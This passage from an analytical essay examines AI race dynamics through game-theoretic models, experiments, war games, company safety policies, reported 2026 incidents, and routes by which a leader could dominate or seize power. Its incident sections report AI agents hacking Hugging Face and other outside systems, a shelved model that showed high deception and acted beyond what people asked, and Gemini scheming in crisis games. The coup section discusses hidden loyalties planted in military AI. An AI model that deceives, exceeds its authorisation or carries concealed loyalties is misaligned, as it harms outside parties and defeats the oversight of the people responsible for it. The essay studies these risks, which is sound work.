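Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, even though much faster detection helps. Suppose, in the same example, that each company thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the companies can still agree to stop at the same moment. The worst case is an average delay between about seven months and 2.3 years. Each company then prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, but the news is too slow to protect a company that stops first, so neither stops.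 If the delay is less than about seven months, a company can risk stopping first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

Reacting to a rival also takes time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy has been most successful. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy their rival's last move. In a long race, the safe and the copying developers usually prevail. In a short race for a large prize, careless developers usually prevail unless the risk of a setback is high. If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, it spreads unless the risk exceeds about 78%, although everyone would be better off with precautions once the risk exceeds 33%. The model leaves out leads, but an intelligence explosion would make the race short and so favor carelessness.

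### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The paper models developers during the takeoff period, from when AI automates AI engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. In this model, capability research becomes more productive as AI improves, and compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous.

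The danger comes from keeping a powerful AI in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one whose behaviour nobody knows yet. If developers slow down, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. In Gan's main case, the benefit of slowing down outweighs the added risk. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only add to the danger, and neither competitors nor a common rule would slow development down.

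In a race among three developers for a commercial prize, arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. A developer that speeds up gets the full improvement in its own chances but adds only a third of the danger that all three would add by speeding up together. Under a common rule, no developer gains an advantage over the others by speeding up, so those setting the rule can weigh the full danger against the value of getting the benefits sooner.

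| Who sets the speed | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five competing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three competing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers whose speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
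| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

All these cases assume that safety research gets 5% of compute. If a common rule set the speed and also raised this share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If developers had to devote 25% to safety but could still race, the chance would fall only to 53.6%, because they would respond by speeding up.

The row with a 12-month limit is the most useful for judging a lead over China. If American companies had a one-year lead and agreed to use all of it, the most Amodei's rule allows, Gan's numbers suggest the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 47%. That is a large reduction, but most of the common rule's safety benefit comes from the extra three years, which a one-year lead would not allow.

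One developer acting alone achieves much less. If it adopts the speed the common rule would set, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Voluntary safety commitments that leave companies free to choose their own speed, such as the White House Accord, do not slow the race in this model.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which based it on judgment. In that example, strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40%, and Gan uses this figure to calculate how effective safety research is. The even split between the prize and the developers' other gains, the growth of compute and the 3% annual discount rate are assumptions.

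Gan also assumes that competing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then sets the reward for speed at the level that produces this share in the model. The model can therefore be used to estimate how strong that reward would have to be for companies to race this fast, but not how fast real companies would race. In Gan's baseline, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for speed produces the assumed share.

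The finding that a common rule would be much safer is more robust than the exact percentages. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the rule still reduces that chance to 3.8%. The 69 months are harder to believe. With compute doubling every six months, developers would have nearly 3,000 times as much compute by the end. Even 0.06% of that would be more than three times what a racing developer uses for capability research at the start. The rule therefore depends on companies buying enormous numbers of chips for nearly six years while using almost none of them to build better AI.

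Gan leaves out leads that developers can see, but the formula for the prize gives some idea of their effect. A developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. By my calculation from Gan's numbers, the leader's gain from arriving a month earlier is about 16% smaller than in a tie, and with a two-year lead it is about half as large as in a tie. The followers' gain from speed also shrinks, though by less, because they are less likely to win whatever they do. This suggests that a lead would weaken the incentive to rush on both sides, but the calculation leaves out how much each fears the other's victory.

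### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

You might expect a sufficiently terrible catastrophe to stop any race. A preemption model first posted in December 2025 has the opposite result. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The one that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π, the AI is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the other country gets a share S. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss C. They can expect:

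- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)C

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)C, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares being first with being second. The country prefers to be first when V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large C is.

Suppose the winner takes everything, deployment costs 1, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. Each country will then want to deploy first once the benefit exceeds 2. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10, the country that deploys expects to gain only if the benefit exceeds 12. If the loss would be 100, the benefit has to exceed 102. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens the region, but countries still want to deploy first once the benefit exceeds 2.

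The size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because someone deploys an equally dangerous AI whether a country comes first or second, so holding back cannot prevent the catastrophe. The size would matter if both countries could wait, or if waiting gave safety researchers more time. It matters in the model by Roussel and colleagues because a country that pauses there makes its own AI safer. Tan acknowledges that other researchers find stable cooperation when countries can decide whether to start a race, but argues that the choice is different once both are already racing. Tan's model is therefore a better fit for a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy than for one that is years away from superintelligence.

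A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 10, suppose it believes that its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. By going first, it expects to avoid a loss of 10 × 0.1 = 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if AI brought no other benefit. If both countries think they are the more careful one, both will hurry. But one of them may be right, in which case its victory is safer than its rival's.

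A lead changes the decision to deploy if everyone can verify it. Tan argues that a leader which knows its rival cannot deploy for a long time can wait until deployment is worth the risk, because it no longer has to fear coming second. Near the end of the race, however, a follower that sees the leader about to win may rush out an unsafe AI of its own. Tan reaches both conclusions by reasoning from the model rather than deriving them from its equations.

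Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure on both sides. With a catastrophe cost of 10, the first country would have a reason to wait as long as is best for the two together only if the second received at least about 45% of the benefits. That is nearly an equal split, and far more than the share of peaceful benefits a country is likely to offer a rival it expects to beat.

### What a lead does in each model

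| Model | Effect of a bigger lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader becomes safer until it can afford full precautions | It has no reason to hurry except the fear of losing, and a follower's recklessness harms nobody |
| Jensen and colleagues | A small compute advantage can lower safety, and a very large one raises it | Rivals keep competing until the gap is hopeless |
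| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The leader may pause and let its rival catch up, or race on | It depends on the danger and on whether the rival would hold back once level |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Each company wants to stop second and so end up ahead | Stopping is permanent, and news of it may travel slowly |
| Gan | Not modelled, but the formula for the prize suggests less hurry on both sides | Once the outcome is fairly certain, speed changes it less |
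| Tan | A verified lead lets the leader wait, but the follower may rush at the end | The winner takes nearly everything |

The models support the claim that a large lead makes a developer more willing to take precautions. They give much less support to the claim that a wider gap makes the world safer, because a follower that still has a chance of winning may become more reckless. Armstrong and colleagues can ignore this risk only because the losing teams in their model never build anything dangerous. If a follower's AI can also cause a catastrophe, as in the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, the leader's precautions don't protect anyone from the follower's mistakes.

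None of the models covers a country that starts with nine times its rival's compute and has AI research that speeds itself up. They treat the lead either as a fixed number or as a gap the rival can close at the same maximum speed. None includes competition between companies within competing countries, so they can't show whether an American lead over China would survive competition between American companies long enough for anyone to use it for safety. The models also leave out theft, which could end a lead overnight, and the attacks on data centres that Katzke and Futerman expect from a country about to lose.

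None of these models uses measurements of enmity, trust or the difficulty of safety among real developers, although most of the results depend on these values. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the leader is two months ahead and precautions take six months, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.3 cuts the leader's chance of disaster from two in three to zero.

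## How people and companies behave under competitive pressure

Models of AI races depend on how developers react when a rival is close, ahead or reckless, and nobody has measured this inside real companies. Researchers have instead studied how people behave in artificial races. AI companies also made several public choices between speed and safety in 2026, though many things besides competition were changing at the time.

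### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe choices

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

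The drawback of Unsafe was the chance of a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. This chance was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The rules imply these average scores in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | One Unsafe choice against a rival that always chooses Safe | Both always choose Unsafe |
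|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

At 60% or 90%, both players lose heavily if they race all the way, but either can win with a single Unsafe choice if the other stays Safe. At 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so recklessness wasn't a mistake in that group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often, but found no evidence of this. They later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%. People in all three groups often chose Unsafe.

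The clearest pattern in the main regressions was that players followed their rivals. These regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 choices, from the second round onwards. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Players whose rivals had chosen Safe were also more likely to switch to Safe, so caution could spread too.

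The evidence about position is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a bigger lead was instead associated with an estimated slight increase in Unsafe play.

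Players who were behind may also have chosen Unsafe for a simpler reason than fear. A player who is sure to lose cannot suffer a setback, and Unsafe still earns 1.4 extra points a round, so choosing it carries no risk at that point. In a real AI race it might, because a follower's AI could cause a disaster even if the follower never took the lead. Players' positions also depended partly on their earlier choices, since those who chose Unsafe moved ahead faster. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their regressions do not isolate cause and effect.

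To interpret the results, they simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. At the lowest risk, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60% risk, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But the simulation fitted the real choices best when its players barely responded to success and often switched at random, so it explains only a little of what people did.

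The experiment cannot show how people behave when a catastrophe would hurt everyone, because each player's recklessness endangered only their own earnings. If the danger were shared, a player might hold back to calm a rival, or might decide, as in Tan's model, that holding back is pointless because the rival will cause the disaster anyway. The experiment also had no comparison group that played without a rival. Some players would probably have chosen Unsafe even with nobody to beat, since it paid more in every round regardless of the race.

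### What happens in war games

Games with more players can include governments, secrecy and force. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that three of its authors helped design and run between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two other actions, such as a treaty, a cyberattack or a new law. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes of these choices. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

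A session usually had 8 to 12 players. Groups from AI companies took part in four sessions and groups from think tanks or other non-profits in seven. Many of the other players were students or people on training courses. In at least ten sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. Five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk more than most people do.

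Companies in the game regularly told governments how much they cared about safety and then neglected it in private. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly continues advancing it. Governments usually reacted late. Cooperation mostly happened when a government imposed it, and deals made in the final minutes often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting.

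Players usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Katzke and Futerman fear such a war, but the games suggest another motive for it. A government sometimes attacked because companies in the other country were neglecting safety, so a country that leads the race recklessly may provoke an attack even from a rival that could accept losing. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, which gives some support to people who expect no single winner.

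Running the sessions made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a guarantee lowers enmity, which makes both sides less willing to take risks with safety.

Games like this can suggest what might happen, but they cannot test it. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so it is no surprise that companies raced ahead. The facilitators decided the results of players' actions and later wrote the paper, largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They did not count how often each pattern occurred or compare sessions with close rivals to sessions in which one side had a long lead. Also, a player who breaks a treaty in the last ten minutes of a game does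 not have to deal with the other side afterward.

AI models could play far more games than people can. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models play the leaders of fictional states in nuclear crises. Over thousands of games, researchers could vary one condition at a time, such as the size of a lead, and count the results. But the models in the study played very differently. Claude managed escalation much as skilled people do, GPT was too optimistic, and Gemini schemed. The results might depend on which model was playing, and researchers would first have to compare the models' play with people's. The study also didn't test races to build AI.

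### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies provide the clearest written evidence that competition weakens safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement described by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

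Competition was not the only reason. Anthropic (2026) said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models arrive before such studies finish. Anthropic also said that policy in Washington had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

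Anthropic had kept its promise while that was manageable. In May 2025, it introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at what it called a reasonable cost. In the July version of its new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, but that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic gave up the promise before competition had made it burdensome, because it expected that to happen.

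Under the new policy, some of Anthropic's safety commitments depend on its competitors. The policy covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to match those measures, and to delay until it can.

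Anthropic's promise makes Aschenbrenner's safety budget company policy, but only for a clear leader. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. With OpenAI so close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a comparable model, so the promise for a clear leader may never apply.

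OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the other developer. The same revision stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this made him wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Another researcher told the magazine that the change was reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to test for before release. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy which of these reasons mattered.

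Companies have also copied each other's safety measures. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Anthropic had hoped for this, and calls it a race to the top. However, publishing a framework takes little effort, and companies can revise one when following it becomes burdensome.

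### Pauses and a cancelled release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI called this "unprecedented", according to tbreak. Until then, much of the concern had been about what customers might do with a finished model, but the attack drew attention to what a model might do while its developer was still training and testing it.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's statement of August 18, describes how the company slowed down. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned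 reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement.

Another reason was that OpenAI decided on August 7 that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

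The new precautions use chips that could otherwise do research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much compute as running it. It also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer with plenty of chips can more easily spare some for precautions, which supports Parrack's view that developers can use extra compute for safety.

Anthropic did not follow at first. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that days before OpenAI's statement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Two weeks later, Anthropic also paused some of its training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This looks like the pattern in the experiment, where a rival's caution encouraged caution. But Anthropic also had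 its own rogue agents to worry about, and it might have paused even if OpenAI had not.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after announcing the pause. On September 28, it said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision as a delay and adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

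In September, AI company leaders Altman and Amodei joined others in the industry in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

These events show that companies can restrain themselves under competitive pressure. In August, OpenAI gave up two weeks of research time while its closest competitor was still insisting that it had no need to slow down, and in September OpenAI gave up a product launch. But the restraint was small. Amodei wants a delay of one or two years, and two weeks is about 4% of one year. Cancelling a release also does not stop a company from using the model internally, where an intelligence explosion would begin. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel the launch, since a model that deceives its users and ignores the limits of its instructions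 is a bad product.

OpenAI had not always been so careful. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The company became more cautious after the harm, although it faced much the same competitors before and after. Basu also reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in the meantime, so the delay did not mean going without new money.

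### Leaders and followers

If falling behind makes developers reckless, followers should be less careful than leaders. The published record of Chinese developers fits this. According to Anthropic's figures, few had published safety test results by 2025, and a DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests far more often than American models.

Chinese developers differ from American ones in many ways besides their place in the race. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many public services to pass a government security assessment, largely about content, so a company may report to officials what an American company would publish. A company that publishes no results may still have run tests. Developers with fewer chips have less computing power for safety work, however fast they are moving. Many of them also let anyone download their models. Users can strip safeguards out of a downloaded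 model, so developers gain less by adding them.

Distillation could also produce unsafe models without anyone deciding to neglect safety. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers to programming and mathematics problems copies that model's skill at those tasks, but may copy few of its refusals. The developer's model would then be less safe because of how the developer caught up, even if its managers cared about safety as much as the leader's did.

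Comparing companies within one country would remove some of these differences, and the American record does not fit a simple rule. In August, OpenAI paused while Anthropic saw no need to slow down, yet Karpf considered Anthropic to be winning the commercial competition in September. OpenAI had just had the more embarrassing accident, which probably explains its pause better than its position in the race does. Two companies over one summer are too little evidence to establish how leaders usually behave.

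### Audits without a speed limit

The US government responded to the summer's accidents with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The one-page accord sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Basu reports that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

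The accord limits how carelessly a company may work but not how fast, so a company could pass every audit and still double the speed of its research. Audits might slow a company indirectly if a bad result delayed a release, and they might reassure each company that its competitors were not skipping tests. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators help most by revealing whether companies are keeping to a slower pace, and the accord doesn't set one. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as already a complete success.

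Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. American law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but it can treat an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a harm to customers.

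Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they say to each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Altman is right about audits and safeguards, which each company can adopt alone. But a company that slows down substantially needs to know whether its competitors will do the same, and the suit makes it legally risky to discuss that with them.

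### Separating competition from other causes

Every frontier developer has always had competitors, so we can't compare them with a company that built similar AI without any. Other conditions also changed at the same time as competition. When Anthropic dropped its promise, its tests had become ambiguous and federal politics had turned against regulation. When OpenAI paused, it had just had a serious accident and was expecting to sell shares. Any of these could have led to the same decision.

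Outsiders also see an uneven sample of decisions. A company has good reasons to announce a pause, which makes it look responsible, and few reasons to announce that it has shortened a test. Warnings that managers ignored usually stay secret unless someone leaks them. The public record may therefore overstate how often companies show restraint. But it may also leave out delays that companies hid to keep competitors from learning they were in trouble.

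A better experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could give some players a head start at random, so that their position didn't depend on earlier choices, and have others work without a rival. They could also make a setback for either player, winner or loser, wipe out both players' earnings. If players who started behind still chose Unsafe more often, the case that falling behind causes recklessness would be much stronger. Running the experiment with managers from AI companies would also help, although even they would be playing for small stakes.

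Company records could provide more evidence about real decisions. An evaluator could record how long each safety test was meant to take, how long it took, how much compute it used and who overruled any warnings, and then compare these records with the dates of competitors' releases. If a company usually tested its models for six weeks, but for only three after a competitor unexpectedly released a better one, competition would probably be the cause, because the competitor's release had nothing to do with the model being tested. If tests were just as short in months without competing releases, competition would be a poor explanation. The evaluators that Anthropic is letting into its offices and the outside evaluators that the accord calls for could both collect such records.

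The November measures against smuggled chips and distillation may provide another test. If they widen the American lead, people who think a lead gives companies time for safety work should expect American companies to test their models for longer, while people who fear that falling behind makes companies desperate should expect Chinese companies to test less. Both could happen at once. Anthropic has also made a promise that others can check. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its best model, it says it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has the risk under control.

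## Whether a leader could dominate, and whether rivals could respond in time

A country that is months ahead in AI can dominate its rivals only by turning its better models into weapons or wealth they cannot match, and it has to do so before they notice and respond. Some weapons take years to build and others take days, so the same lead could be decisive for one purpose and useless for another.

### The Gulf War as a model

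In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI might produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

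If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But the United States may lead China by only nine months today, which would equal about seven and a half years. Armies have often lost to opponents whose equipment was older than theirs by a wider margin.

The comparison also leaves out the time it takes to build weapons. The coalition's arsenal had taken years to produce, and its ground troops attacked only after more than five weeks of bombing. A country whose AI designs a better missile still has to manufacture it, test it and learn to use it. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed this up, but he still thinks it would take "a matter of years" before older militaries were hopelessly outclassed.

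Aschenbrenner's examples of how a lead of a few months could be decisive include hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders, and new biological weapons. None of these needs much manufacturing. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale suggests judging any such route by what materials it needs, how long the attacker would have to control the AI, and what could counter it. Cyberweapons need only a computer, so hacking is the quickest route, though victims can disconnect and repair their systems. An attacker that paralysed an army for a week would need other forces ready to act during that time.

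Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and interceptors could stop any missiles it still managed to launch. As an example of missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders shot down 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities.

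An attacker could do better by combining methods. If it first destroyed 95% of 300 missiles on the ground, 15 would remain, and a 99% effective defence would have about a 14% chance of letting at least one through. But the attacker could not test either percentage under wartime conditions beforehand, and a single overlooked submarine might make both wrong. The rival would not know the true figures either, and doubts about its own deterrent might lead it to give in to threats or to fire early.

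A lead of months could let a country do enormous damage, especially by hacking, but would probably not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. A lead of several years is more worrying because the leader would have time to build sensors, drones and interceptors. Even then, the leader might win a war without gaining control of the defeated country, as in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Iraq's government in place.

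### Getting rich enough to dominate

A leader might instead outgrow everyone else. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI would keep growing and when it would fade. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself so strongly that nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time. Such a lead would give the leader the resources to dominate, but Sytsma leaves open whether the leader would want to use them or could turn them into military power.

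His model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI, in how widely their economies use it, and in how much hardware they have. Better AI gets more use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies technology and adopts it, which tends to close the gaps. If hardware is plentiful and both the quality gap and the usage gap would shrink on their own, the lead grows only when

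β × ρ > (closing rate of the quality gap) × (closing rate of the usage gap),

where β measures how much wider use improves the AI and ρ measures how much better AI widens its use. Suppose each gap would close at a rate of 0.2 a year. The right-hand side is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though nobody's AI is improving itself. When the quality gap does feed on itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion that only the leader had, the lead always grows.

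A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead. If the leader uses its extra income to buy chips and data centres faster than the follower can, the follower stays short of hardware.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half. When investment responded quickly to profits, a hundredfold gap opened in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. The length of the head start barely affected how often the follower caught up. In this model, even a two-year head start is not enough to begin a permanent divergence unless the feedback is strong, in which case a few months are enough.

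These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. In about five-eighths of the range he sampled for the quality gap, the gap reinforces itself. Roughly four in five runs from that part of the range reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the rest. Those self-reinforcing runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model is therefore good evidence that an intelligence explosion confined to one country would make that country overwhelmingly rich, but not about whether such an explosion will happen.

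Even with an explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to open on average. During that decade the follower would keep its army and nuclear weapons, and it could see its position getting worse. Sytsma leaves out how it might respond, such as by forming alliances. He also assumes that AI can replace workers in every job, that companies can rely on it, and that nobody loses control of it. If AI could not replace workers in some jobs, the speed and size of the divergence would change, but it could still happen. No historical data exist for β and ρ, so he let both vary from 0 to 1.

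He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times its own:

| Follower's response, at full strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, no explosion | Hundredfold gap avoided, explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and investment in hardware | 93% | 12% |
| Restrict where the leader can sell and use its AI | 19% | 1% |

Acting sooner raised the 12% to about 25%. But if the United States is the leader, China would have to restrict America's supply of chips, and it does not control the companies that make them. Its closest equivalent is its export controls on critical minerals. Concentrated compute therefore adds to the leader's head start and deprives the follower of its most effective response.

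### Power at home

To seize power, a group inside the leading country would have to overcome that country's courts, elections and armed forces, but not another nuclear power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI could make their cooperation unnecessary. A head of government might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Developers might give military AI a hidden loyalty that no test detects and that the AI acts on only after the armed forces depend on it. Or a few insiders might keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves.

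Concentrated compute makes the last of these easier. Chan and colleagues' rough estimate of OpenAI's capacity implies that someone who secretly diverted 1% of it would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers working for them, all of them AIs that would not leak the project to journalists.

Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator could use robot police and soldiers, programmed to obey perfectly, to remove any risk of a coup or popular rebellion. He has China in mind, but the robots would also obey whoever controlled them in Washington. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled an advanced AI for a few hours, or soldiers who held it for a few days, could gain a decisive advantage. A few hours might be enough to steal a model or plant a hidden instruction. Taking over a country would probably take much longer, and a government that noticed could cut the power to the data centre.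 The most dangerous group would therefore include both people who run the AI and officials who could stop anyone from interfering.

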